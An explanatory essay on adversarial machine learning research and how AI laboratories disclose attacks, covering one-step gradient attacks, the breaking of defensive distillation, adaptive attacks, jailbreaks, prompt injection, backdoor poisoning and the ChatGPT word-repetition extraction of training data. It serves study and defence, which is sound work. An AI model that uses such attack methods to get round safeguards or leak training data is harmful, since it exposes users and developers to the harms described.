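# Publishing attacks on machine learning systems: open research and security at large AI laboratories

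## What attack research is and why companies may want to withhold it

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies how AI systems fail when someone tries to make them fail. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's rules, and the attacks target what it has learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject from a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Companies that sell AI systems do much of this research themselves, so the person who finds a flaw often works for the firm whose product has it, or for a rival.

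Most of the attacks target either classifiers or language models. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or the digit 3 and the digit 7. It combines the numbers that make up the input with internal numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each category. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on examples with known answers. A language model continues text, which lets it answer questions or write code, and developers usually train it further to refuse some requests. Either kind becomes a deployed model once outsiders can use it, whether through a product, an interface for programmers or downloadable weights. Unlike a flaw in a laboratory model, which hurts nobody directly, a flaw in a deployed model exposes people to harm from the day someone finds it. If the weights are downloadable, the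 developer cannot recall the copies.

### The one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker may choose which wrong output, or may only want an error. Early work on deep networks had already turned up image changes too small for the eye to see that made a network misread a picture, but finding them took an expensive search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one line of arithmetic:

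x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel), y is the correct label, θ is the model's weights and J is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, as +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε sets the size of the step. Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss.

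A linear model shows why such a small step can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average absolute weight is 0.1. The attacker picks ε = 0.01, raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Every change raises the score, by an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so over 1,000 inputs the score rises by 1.0. If the classifier answers "yes" to any score above zero, an example that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

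Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.1 in size, they would typically shift the score by about 0.03. The attack works because each change is aligned with the sign of its weight, and its effect grows with the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, which is typical for a photograph, the same attack would move the score by 100.

Goodfellow and his co-authors, all at Google, tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The researchers also showed a case where ε = 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a deep network, misclassify a photograph. That is roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

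The same formula works on deep networks, but the reason is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly, so the sum above applies to them too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this premise, finding that a network's response changes slope more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction.

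### Poisoning, extraction and jailbreaks

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes some of the examples a model learns from, and so has no need to alter its inputs afterwards. One variety, the backdoor, teaches the model to respond to a trigger. For example, the model might give every picture with a small white square in the corner the label the attacker wants, but behave normally on everything else. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to security tools, with attacks in 2006 on software that wrote signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters.

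An extraction attack recovers training data, or parts of the model itself, from the model's outputs. Recovering a medical record from the training data harms the patient, while recovering details of the model's weights or design harms the company that paid for the training.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives outputs its safeguards should block, such as help with a weapon. It is universal if it works across many harmful requests. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

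All of these attacks depend on how much the attacker knows. The one-step formula, for example, needs the gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. Security researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and "black-box" if the attacker can only send queries. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. In one of Goodfellow's tests, images computed on one network made a second network, trained differently, err 40.9% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own model and then use it on someone else's. A flaw that can be exploited in several developers' models is called transferable, and no single developer can fix it for all of them.

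As Vassilev and colleagues note, nobody can prove that the machine learning methods in wide use are secure in the way that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, so the main way to learn whether a defence holds is for someone to attack it and report the result.

### Who has a stake in a finding

The finder of a flaw wants credit, which for a scientist mostly means publication. The finder's employer pays for the work and commonly approves papers before they go out. The developer of the affected model is usually the only party able to change it. Users bear the damage and seldom hear of a flaw before it is public. Attackers may learn of it from the paper, or may have known about it for months. Governments write the laws that can expose a finder to prosecution or protect them from it. They also do some of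 the research, and staff of the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute helped write the NIST taxonomy.

One organisation can hold several of these positions. When Google's scientists attacked GoogLeNet, the employer and the affected developer were the same company. When Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, finds a flaw in Microsoft's software, the employer is a competitor of the affected developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now has one policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), and another for flaws that outsiders report to it.

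### Three reasons to withhold

A company that withholds an attack paper may fear that the finding will help attackers, help competitors, or embarrass the company or a rival. People who argue about publication tend to conflate these concerns, which call for different remedies.

Companies most readily justify withholding attack research by saying that it could help attackers, and this worry has substance. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of software flaws "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that were released after researchers had demonstrated the flaws they exploited. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, disagreed with Culp's conclusion but explained that once somebody writes a tool that exploits a flaw, people with no skill can use it. In machine learning, there can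 be very little difference between describing an attack and supplying the tool. The one-step attack is a single formula, and a jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste.

Defenders need the same information, however. Goodfellow and his co-authors used their formula to produce altered digits and trained a network on them. The trained network misread 17.9% of such digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without that training. The test used the same one-step method that had produced the training examples, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle other attacks. But the remedy relied on the attack method, so withholding the method would have meant withholding the remedy too.

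Companies may withhold research for ordinary commercial reasons. A paper may reveal how a company trained its model or what makes a product good, and a rival may copy it, whether or not publication endangers the public. Carlini, who attacks machine learning systems for a living, explains his choice to work at Anthropic in *career update*. He found that people there wanted to keep model training and product design in-house, but held that safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". Staff told him this during about twenty hours of conversation before he joined, so it is better evidence of their views than of what the company releases. Safety and commercial secrets can also overlap, since an extraction attack that recovers part of a model is both a security finding and a leak of trade secrets.

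Embarrassment is harder to document, because few companies give it as a reason. In another essay, a defence of full disclosure, Schneier argues that a flaw mostly harms the user, so to the vendor it is a public relations problem. The clearest recent allegation concerns Google DeepMind. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which relays a Financial Times report, the company held back papers with comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, and blocked some that exposed weaknesses in other firms' systems to avoid seeming hostile. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research, but did not address the particular papers.

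One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the company willing to publish. A company worried about attackers should be willing to publish once a fix is out, because the danger to users then falls, and to warn the affected developer privately in the meantime. A company protecting a commercial secret has less reason to withhold it once rivals catch up. Embarrassment may remain a concern indefinitely, and a company anxious not to look hostile may prefer never to tell the rival about the attack. Outsiders rarely know enough to apply this test, and a company with mixed motives can truthfully cite the most respectable one.

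Companies can have mixed motives for withholding attack research, as Cisco's conduct in 2005 shows. Mike Lynn, a security researcher, demonstrated at the Black Hat conference how to run attack code on Cisco's routers. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Cisco had his slides cut out of the printed materials and then took legal action, claiming that he had disclosed trade secrets. The talk could have helped attackers, and it embarrassed Cisco, but Cisco based its legal claim on commercial secrecy.

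### How software security arrived at a deadline

By then the software industry had been arguing for well over a decade about whether to publish security flaws. In the early years researchers reported flaws privately to the vendor. After 1988 they could send them to CERT, a clearing house that checked each report, alerted the vendor and published only when a fix was ready. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry. According to Schneier, many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers who complained.

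Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details for everyone, grew out of that frustration. Its main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He argued that the honest finder of a flaw is often not the first to find it, so silence protects users less than it seems to. He conceded that a public exploit can do major damage and that it is hard to say what would have happened without it.

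The compromise was to tell the vendor first and publish later. Software companies called this "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft replaced the loaded word "responsible" with "coordinated". Schneier argues that the compromise works only while vendors face the threat of publication. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014, reached a similar view from experience. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, so the team gave every vendor a 90-day deadline instead.

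The deadline immediately caused friction. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reports that the team published an unpatched Microsoft flaw in January 2015 and did the same to Apple within two weeks. The team soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix, and Google (2015) extended the 90-day rule to the rest of the company.

Project Zero (2019), on a policy page last updated in July 2025, counts 2,131 flaws subject to its deadline. It published 95 of them without a patch, and vendors met the deadline for the other 95.5%. The team's own figures show that vendors can meet a deadline when they believe the team will publish, but they don't measure how many users were harmed.

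Today coordinated disclosure usually means telling the affected developer first and publishing after an agreed or announced period, called the disclosure window. Project Zero uses "coordinated" only when the vendor picks the date. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes 90 days as the common baseline, with CERT at 45 and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, at 120. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* includes a call for much shorter windows, because whoever finds a flaw is now unlikely to be the only one who knows about it. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) shared an article proposing that governments help coordinate the whole process.

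All these windows assume that the developer can produce a fix. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the record of a workshop of security and AI specialists, give reasons to doubt that for AI systems:

- The flaw comes from the interaction of training data and training method, so it is hard to predict before training is complete.
- A repair may mean retraining the model at great expense, may make it worse at its normal work, or may be impossible.
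- Models change often and exist in many local versions, so an attack or a remedy that works on one may fail on the next.
- People disagree about what counts as a flaw. Sunglasses defeat some face recognition, and nobody would call wearing them an attack.

The linear classifier above has no faulty line of code to correct, because the attacker exploits the same weights that let it tell a 3 from a 7. Schneier supported full disclosure, but in 2001 he made an exception for flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody can easily fix and that would do serious harm if exploited.

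## How published attacks exposed defences that did not work

Research on fooling learned systems started with spam. A simple filter is a linear classifier that gives each word a weight and blocks any message whose total is above some threshold. Suppose a message is 2.0 over the threshold, and the spammer knows six harmless words that each weigh −0.4. Adding all six lowers the total by 2.4, so the message gets through with its advertisement unchanged. The filter's owner can retrain it on messages like this one, but the spammer can then work out the new weights.

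*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the study of attacks on learned models to papers by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Lowd and Meek in 2005. Barreno and colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* in 2006, and Biggio and colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues reported in the same year that deep networks for recognising images were also vulnerable to such attacks. Goodfellow's one-step formula for generating them followed in 2014.

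From then on, a cycle repeated. Somebody published a defence with good test results, somebody else broke it with an adaptive attack, and researchers then expected more rigorous tests of the next defence.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the early tests were weak. Researchers can evaluate a network's robustness by trying to prove that no small change to an input can fool it, or by searching for a change that does. Proof is so difficult that every attempt at the time relied on approximations. A successful search proves that the network can be fooled, but a failed search may mean either that the network is robust or that the search was poor. A paper that lists the known attacks its defence stopped has therefore shown only that those searches failed.

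### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) presented a defence that looked like a breakthrough. They adapted distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one.

The defence depends on the last step of a classifier. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

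F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

Z(x)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature pulls the probabilities together. With two classes and logits of 5 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives about 95% and 5%, while a temperature of 100 gives about 51% and 49%. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images at a high temperature.
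2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Attacks at the time followed the gradient, so Papernot and his co-authors wanted to shrink it. They showed mathematically that keeping the temperature high does this. They expected the weights to retain the effect after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

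The researchers tested the defence with an attack from their own earlier work, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They let it alter at most 112 pixels, about 14% of a digit image. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network choose each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time (about four attempts in 900) against one distilled at a temperature of 100. On small colour photographs, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

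They also found that the gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as evidence of a smoother network. Such small gradients are odd in a network that still tells a 7 from a 1 about as well as before, because its answer has to change somewhere between the two. If the gradient is almost zero nearly everywhere, that change must be abrupt.

### Why the evidence misled

When Carlini and Wagner, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt the defence, they also found that the existing attacks failed, and they looked into why.

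During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so the network learns to produce logits that are larger by roughly the same factor. In the experiment, the logits for an image had an average total size of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. In the two-class example, logits of 5 and 2 would become 500 and 200. The softmax then gives the second class a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives no direction to an attack that follows it.

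The network still picks the class with the largest logit, though, so scaling logits of 5 and 2 up to 500 and 200 doesn't change its choice. An altered image that reverses the order of the small logits would also reverse the order of the large ones. A distilled network is not an exact scaled-up copy of an ordinary one, so this example is not proof, but it shows how searching for such an image can become much harder even if the network is not much harder to fool.

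Another version of Papernot's attack used the logits directly, where this rounding does no harm. It failed on distilled networks because it treated every change in a logit as equally important. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has a probability of practically zero, whereas a leading class whose logit drops from 10 to 0 may lose its lead. Distillation magnified the irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones, so the attack rejected pixels that would have helped it.

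Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). Their main change was to divide the logits by the temperature again before computing the gradient, and two smaller changes made the choice of pixels more efficient. Against a distilled network, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of digit images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed more pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but they found no sign that distillation had made the network safer.

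### The smallest change that works

A month later they published a general method, which did not depend on repairing anyone else's. It looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

while every pixel of the altered image stays between 0 and 1. D measures the size of the change. The function f is a penalty for failing to fool the network, and c sets how much the penalty counts. For a target class t, their penalty was

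f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

When κ is zero, the penalty is how far the target class's logit falls below the highest logit. If the highest logit is 5 and the target's is 2, the penalty is 3, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target's logit exceeds all others by κ, which produces an image that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

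If c is too small, the penalty for failing to change the classification is too weak, and the search leaves the image alone. If c is too large, the penalty dominates, and the search alters the image more than it needs to. On the digits, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, but with larger changes to the image. The method therefore tries different values of c and keeps the smallest that succeeds.

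Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier papers had most often recommended for attacks. The penalty they chose is computed from the logits, before the softmax, so the rounding that had defeated earlier attacks could not affect it.

This attack succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. This held for three measures of the size of the change to the image: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance from the original, and the largest change to any one pixel. The table compares the results of the three papers.

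| Attack | Images | Success on ordinary network | Success on distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Digits | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Photographs | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Carlini and Wagner, July 2016 | Digits | 86% | 96.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, August 2016 | Digits and photographs | 100% | 100% |

Distillation did force the attacker to change the images slightly more. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for the photographs. Changing one grey pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.0, so even 0.60 is a tiny change.

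In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel reported, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that the defence also stopped the one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner agreed that it did, even after they rescaled the logits, and said they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's do get past distillation, including a version of the one-step attack that aims at a chosen class. These results are hard to reconcile, but the defence fails either way, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

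Papernot and colleagues responded with *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the new version of the defence addressed the numerical instabilities of the old one. The survey also classes distillation as gradient masking, a term researchers already used for defences that hide the gradient from the attacker but do not remove the adversarial examples.

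Carlini and Wagner concluded from the episode that when an attack fails against a new defence, the designer should find out why and look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack. They also proposed making high-confidence adversarial examples on an unprotected network and checking whether they fool the protected one, a test that distillation also failed. They put their code online, so anyone with a new defence could run the attack against it before publishing. Evtimov and colleagues write that many later attacks were based on the method.

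### Better tests, and more broken defences

Many of the next defences failed for a similar reason. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner presented in 2018, examined the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference. Carlini writes on his website that most of them were ineffective and had only stopped the existing attack algorithms from working. The paper won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference.

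Athalye and his co-authors dealt with missing gradients in two main ways. Some defences clean up an image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker can run the real defence forwards, then compute the gradient backwards as if the cleaning step had done nothing. This works because a good cleaning step barely changes the image. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient points somewhere different each time, and the attacker averages it over many random draws.

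Testing standards rose quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack on their own defence in 2017, a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. People on both sides of the earlier dispute helped bring this about. Carlini, Papernot and Goodfellow were among the nine researchers who wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences.

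Tramèr and his co-authors wanted to know whether defences that had been tested more thoroughly held up better. They picked thirteen that three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had recently accepted, each illustrating a different idea. They reported results for every defence they selected, not only the ones that were easiest to break, although the selection was not a random sample of the field. All thirteen defences were weaker than their papers had claimed.

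One defence was designed to disrupt the gradients that many attacks rely on. In each layer of the network it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to an image could make the output jump. Its designers reported that a version trained on adversarial examples kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than training on adversarial examples achieves without the defence.

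Another defence added noise to each image and measured how the scores changed, on the theory that noise would affect altered images more than real ones. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The theory held for the attacks they had tried, which produced images that were misclassified either barely or with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues built altered images whose scores matched those of a real picture of another class. Once they also accounted for the added noise, the detector caught none of the images.

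Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence to survive, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". It had a separate detector for each class. The one fault in the designers' own adaptive attack was that it tried to fool every detector, when it only had to fool the one for the class the network had chosen. A corrected attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. These falls were comparatively small, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could push the figures much lower. They also said they did not consider the ideas behind the thirteen defences worthless.

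The researchers who broke the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. Every attack used tools that others had already published, and each was simpler than the attack in the defence's own paper. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and each took a careful reading of the paper and usually of the code. Much of the knowledge the researchers relied on was therefore about how earlier defences had failed, which they could learn because others had published those failures. They thought the published record still left out too much, because attack papers usually presented only the attack that finally worked, so they also described their first guesses and dead ends for each defence.

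Before submitting the paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial examples so that they could check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not respond. Tramèr and colleagues described this as being "in the spirit of responsible disclosure", but unlike Project Zero, they had no need to allow time for a fix, because they were testing research code and not a deployed model. The advance notice mainly helped to keep the paper accurate. In one case, the correspondence established that a team's attack code had deliberately omitted a standard step, taking the sign of the gradient, an omission that an outsider might have thought was a mistake.

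### Were the threats realistic?

Critics also drew their best argument from the fact that nobody used these defences. Nearly all the work assumed an attacker who can alter every pixel of an image, but only by a tiny amount. Gilmer and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). According to Evtimov and colleagues, Gilmer's group found no realistic situation in which an attacker needs the change to be invisible, and many in which a cruder attack would work.

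Evtimov and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, reached the same view after trying to break deployed machine learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They concluded that most of the relevant attackers cannot make tiny adjustments to the numbers that reach the model, and that an attacker who can make them does not have to keep them tiny. Someone who controls the image can replace it. Other researchers had made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of road signs and lane markings onto the road.

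Many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, rather than in the models themselves. They also identified two defences that research on single networks would not have suggested. Physical objects designed to fool a camera tended to work in some frames of a video and fail in others, which a defender could use as a warning sign. Even an attacker who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so locking people out after several suspicious inputs would help.

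Practitioners also seem to have been unimpressed by the threat described in academic research. *Ares* (2022), which presents software for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic".

Defenders of the research have two replies. The first is that some attackers do fit the description. A criminal can defeat the purpose of a malware classifier by slightly changing a malicious program so that it still runs but the classifier passes it as harmless. This is a fair point about malware, but most of the papers were about photographs.

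A network that misreads an image after an invisible change is also unlikely to withstand a larger one. Resisting tiny changes is therefore a minimum requirement, and researchers can measure it exactly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds a scientific reason for studying this resistance. Networks are more accurate than people at some tasks, yet a small alteration can make them no more accurate than guessing, which suggests that they make decisions very differently from people.

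The critics have the stronger case on practical danger, and their evidence comes from systems in use, but their objection does not undermine the lesson about testing. The designers of these defences chose a simple problem, stated it precisely, passed peer review and still overestimated how well their defences worked, so there was little reason to trust a company's informal assurance about a messier problem. Evtimov and colleagues similarly cite the repeated failures as proof that defenders must plan for opponents who adapt.

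If the threats were artificial, publishing the attacks also carried almost no risk. The benefits of publication in this period are well documented, but the period therefore offers little evidence about how to weigh those benefits against harm to users.

### The same cycle with language models

Researchers have since turned to language models, where attackers are real and don't have to make their changes invisible. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shift has made the research harder to do well. ICML published the paper in 2026 under a stronger title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its four authors, who include Carlini and Tramèr, work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich.

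Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful attack. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. People without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers commonly use a second language model as a judge, but many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

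Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter and see what happens, but can't change a word by 1%, so gradients are much less helpful. Automated attacks found worse failures in image models than people did, but Rando and colleagues reported that skilled people still beat automated methods on language models. A defender therefore can't be reassured when a standard automated attack fails, and has even less evidence that a defence works than Papernot's team had in 2015.

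There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may do. Someone with the weights of a language model can retrain it to remove its refusals. Retraining an image classifier to give wrong answers would be pointless, since anybody can do it. At the other extreme, a user can ask a language model to repeat a harmful sentence, but nobody learns anything about its safeguards if it does.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism. One is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a classifier has to label cats as cats and nothing else as a cat, while a language model only has to avoid explaining things like how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split the request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept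 that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved and that most models still give harmful answers under them.

Their paper relies on case studies and does not measure progress over time. If the tests are as unreliable as they say, it is also hard to be sure there has been no progress. But in October 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences for language models had again failed in tests against attackers who adapted to them.

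Rando and colleagues recommend that authors state whether an attack paper is meant to expose a real danger or to advance the science. A demonstration of a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific progress, they would prefer a narrow problem with exact rules, such as the tiny-change problem for images. They argue that a field that can't solve the narrow problem has little hope of solving the broad one.

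Either kind of paper is harder to check when the target is a commercial model. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code of all thirteen defences, and anyone can still repeat their attacks. The developer of a closed language model, however, can change it at any time without announcing it. If an attack stops working, the researcher may not know whether the company repaired the flaw, blocked that particular prompt or replaced the model. Other researchers may also be unable to verify the original finding, because the version that was attacked may no longer be available.

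## What changed when the targets were commercial products

Unlike the thirteen defences that Tramèr and his co-authors broke, a commercial product has users and a company behind it, and an attack can harm both. The company can also respond by repairing the flaw, blocking the attack, or asking the researchers to leave something out of the paper. Carlini co-wrote four papers, published between 2020 and 2024, that dealt with these issues in different ways. Since he worked on all four, the differences probably have more to do with the flaws and the companies than with the researchers' principles.

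### GPT-2: a target chosen to limit harm

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that an outsider could recover passages of a model's training text just by querying it. Many researchers had thought this unlikely for large models, because a model that memorises its training text should predict that text much better than new text, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 predicted it only slightly better. But that comparison is an average, which can hide a small number of passages that the model has memorised word for word.

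The team chose GPT-2 partly because attacking it would do little damage. The training text came from public web pages, so anything the attack recovered was already online. OpenAI had also released the weights, so anyone could run the attack on their own copy without paying for queries.

The researchers had GPT-2 write 600,000 short passages and looked for the memorised ones. Memorised text is easy for a model to predict, but so is repetitive text, such as "I love you" repeated many times. One way to tell them apart was to run each passage through an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text very well but doesn't use GPT-2's training data. A passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but the program can't shrink much is probably memorised.

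The researchers used several tests of this kind to select 1,800 passages and searched the web for each one. OpenAI then checked the passages against its unreleased training data. The training data contained 604 of them, and the best combination of methods was right 67% of the time. Of the 604, 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 included contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals.

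Carlini later explained in *Privacy, copyright and generative models* that the total was low because the team had to check every passage by hand, so the true rate of memorisation was probably much higher. He also warned that facts about GPT-2 may not hold for larger and better models.

The team told OpenAI what it had found, which was simple because two of the researchers worked there. Delaying publication would have served little purpose, because OpenAI could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. The researchers masked personal details in the paper and got permission from the one person whose entry they partly showed. They admitted that masking did not fully protect people, since anyone could repeat the attack, and they put their code online.

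The remedies the researchers proposed were for future models. Developers could remove duplicate documents from the training data, or use differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example but usually makes it less accurate. The researchers could not contact everyone who was training a large model, so the paper had to serve as the warning.

### ChatGPT: ninety days and a blocked prompt

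Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from ChatGPT, which a hundred million people used every week. ChatGPT seemed safe at first. Under the older kind of attack, 0.02% of its output tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from known web text, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

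The team found the flaw by accident. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr was working on another paper on 11 July 2023 when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated a word. On 31 July the researchers realised that some of the strange output was training data. They developed an attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions the model began producing other text, a small part of which was copied from its training data. The word "company" produced training data 164 times as often as "know".

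OpenAI's training data was secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web text. They counted an output as memorised only if it shared 50 tokens in a row with that text. They chose this threshold because news articles written after the text was collected never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from quotations. This cautious test identified 70 of 494 outputs as memorised, while searching the web by hand identified 150.

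The team spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but the estimate assumed that ChatGPT's memorisation would follow the same curve as a much smaller model's.

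The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The flaw affected no other commercial model they had tested, so only OpenAI needed to act. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study. Seven of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI that reportedly blocked a later paper about a ChatGPT vulnerability.

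They held back very little, publishing the prompt, a complete transcript and the 100 longest passages. The behaviour was already partly known during the 90 days, because other people had found it independently by early August and discussed it on Twitter, though they had not realised that the text was training data.

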